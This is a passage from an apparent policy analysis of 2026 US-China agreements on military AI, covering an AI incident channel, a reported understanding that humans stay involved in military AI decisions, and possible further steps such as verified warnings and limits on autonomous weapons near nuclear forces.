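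The two presidents nevertheless set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That may do more than the AI channel to prevent an accidental war, since officers could use a military link whether or not AI had caused the crisis.

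The two governments described even this modest agreement differently. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. This difference is harmless, but a similar disagreement over the term "human control" would not be.

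### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had made an agreement much broader than the one in Lima. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
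- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These would affect the tank-hunting drone very differently. The first might forbid it, because no person is involved when the drone picks a tank. The effect of the second depends on whether destroying a tank counts as a major action. The third would allow the drone, as long as a person ordered the operation. All three would cover a nuclear launch, so the understanding may indirectly reaffirm the Lima statement.

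Bessent is not responsible for weapons policy, and neither government seems to have published a text of the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it will work. In the same week, at the UN talks in Geneva, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. American officials may see no contradiction, since the third version would require little or no change to how American forces operate.

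Bessent also said that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy wouldn't affect it. An official in an administration that often invokes foreign competitors was arguing that the two countries could race to build better AI and still accept a limit on its military use. If he described the understanding correctly, critics of human-control rules can no longer assume that Beijing would refuse any limit on conventional weapons, though they can still doubt that it would comply.

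### What the two governments could do next

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Outside government, Brookings has published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

The simplest step would be to publish the Shenzhen understanding as one agreed text in both languages, with an example of what counts as a major military action. The governments could also list the incidents that each must report through the new channel, such as an armed drone that has lost contact and is heading for the other side's ships. Such a report would reveal little about the drone's software and could keep the other side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

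The United States and China could extend the Lima statement to warning systems. Each could promise that people will check any AI warning of an attack against a second, independent source before leaders act on it, for example by checking satellite data against radar. This promise would be as hard to verify as the original one, but neither country would gain much by breaking it, because both want to avoid acting on a false alarm.

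A promise not to let autonomous weapons attack nuclear forces would be harder to make. The United States might have to keep its autonomous drones away from DF-26 launchers that were firing conventional missiles at its ships, and China could exploit this by mixing nuclear and conventional launchers. China would have to accept a similar restriction on autonomous weapons that hunt submarines, because some American submarines carry nuclear missiles. Both countries would be giving up something useful, so their responses to such a proposal would reveal much more than the Lima statement did about whether they would accept a real limit.
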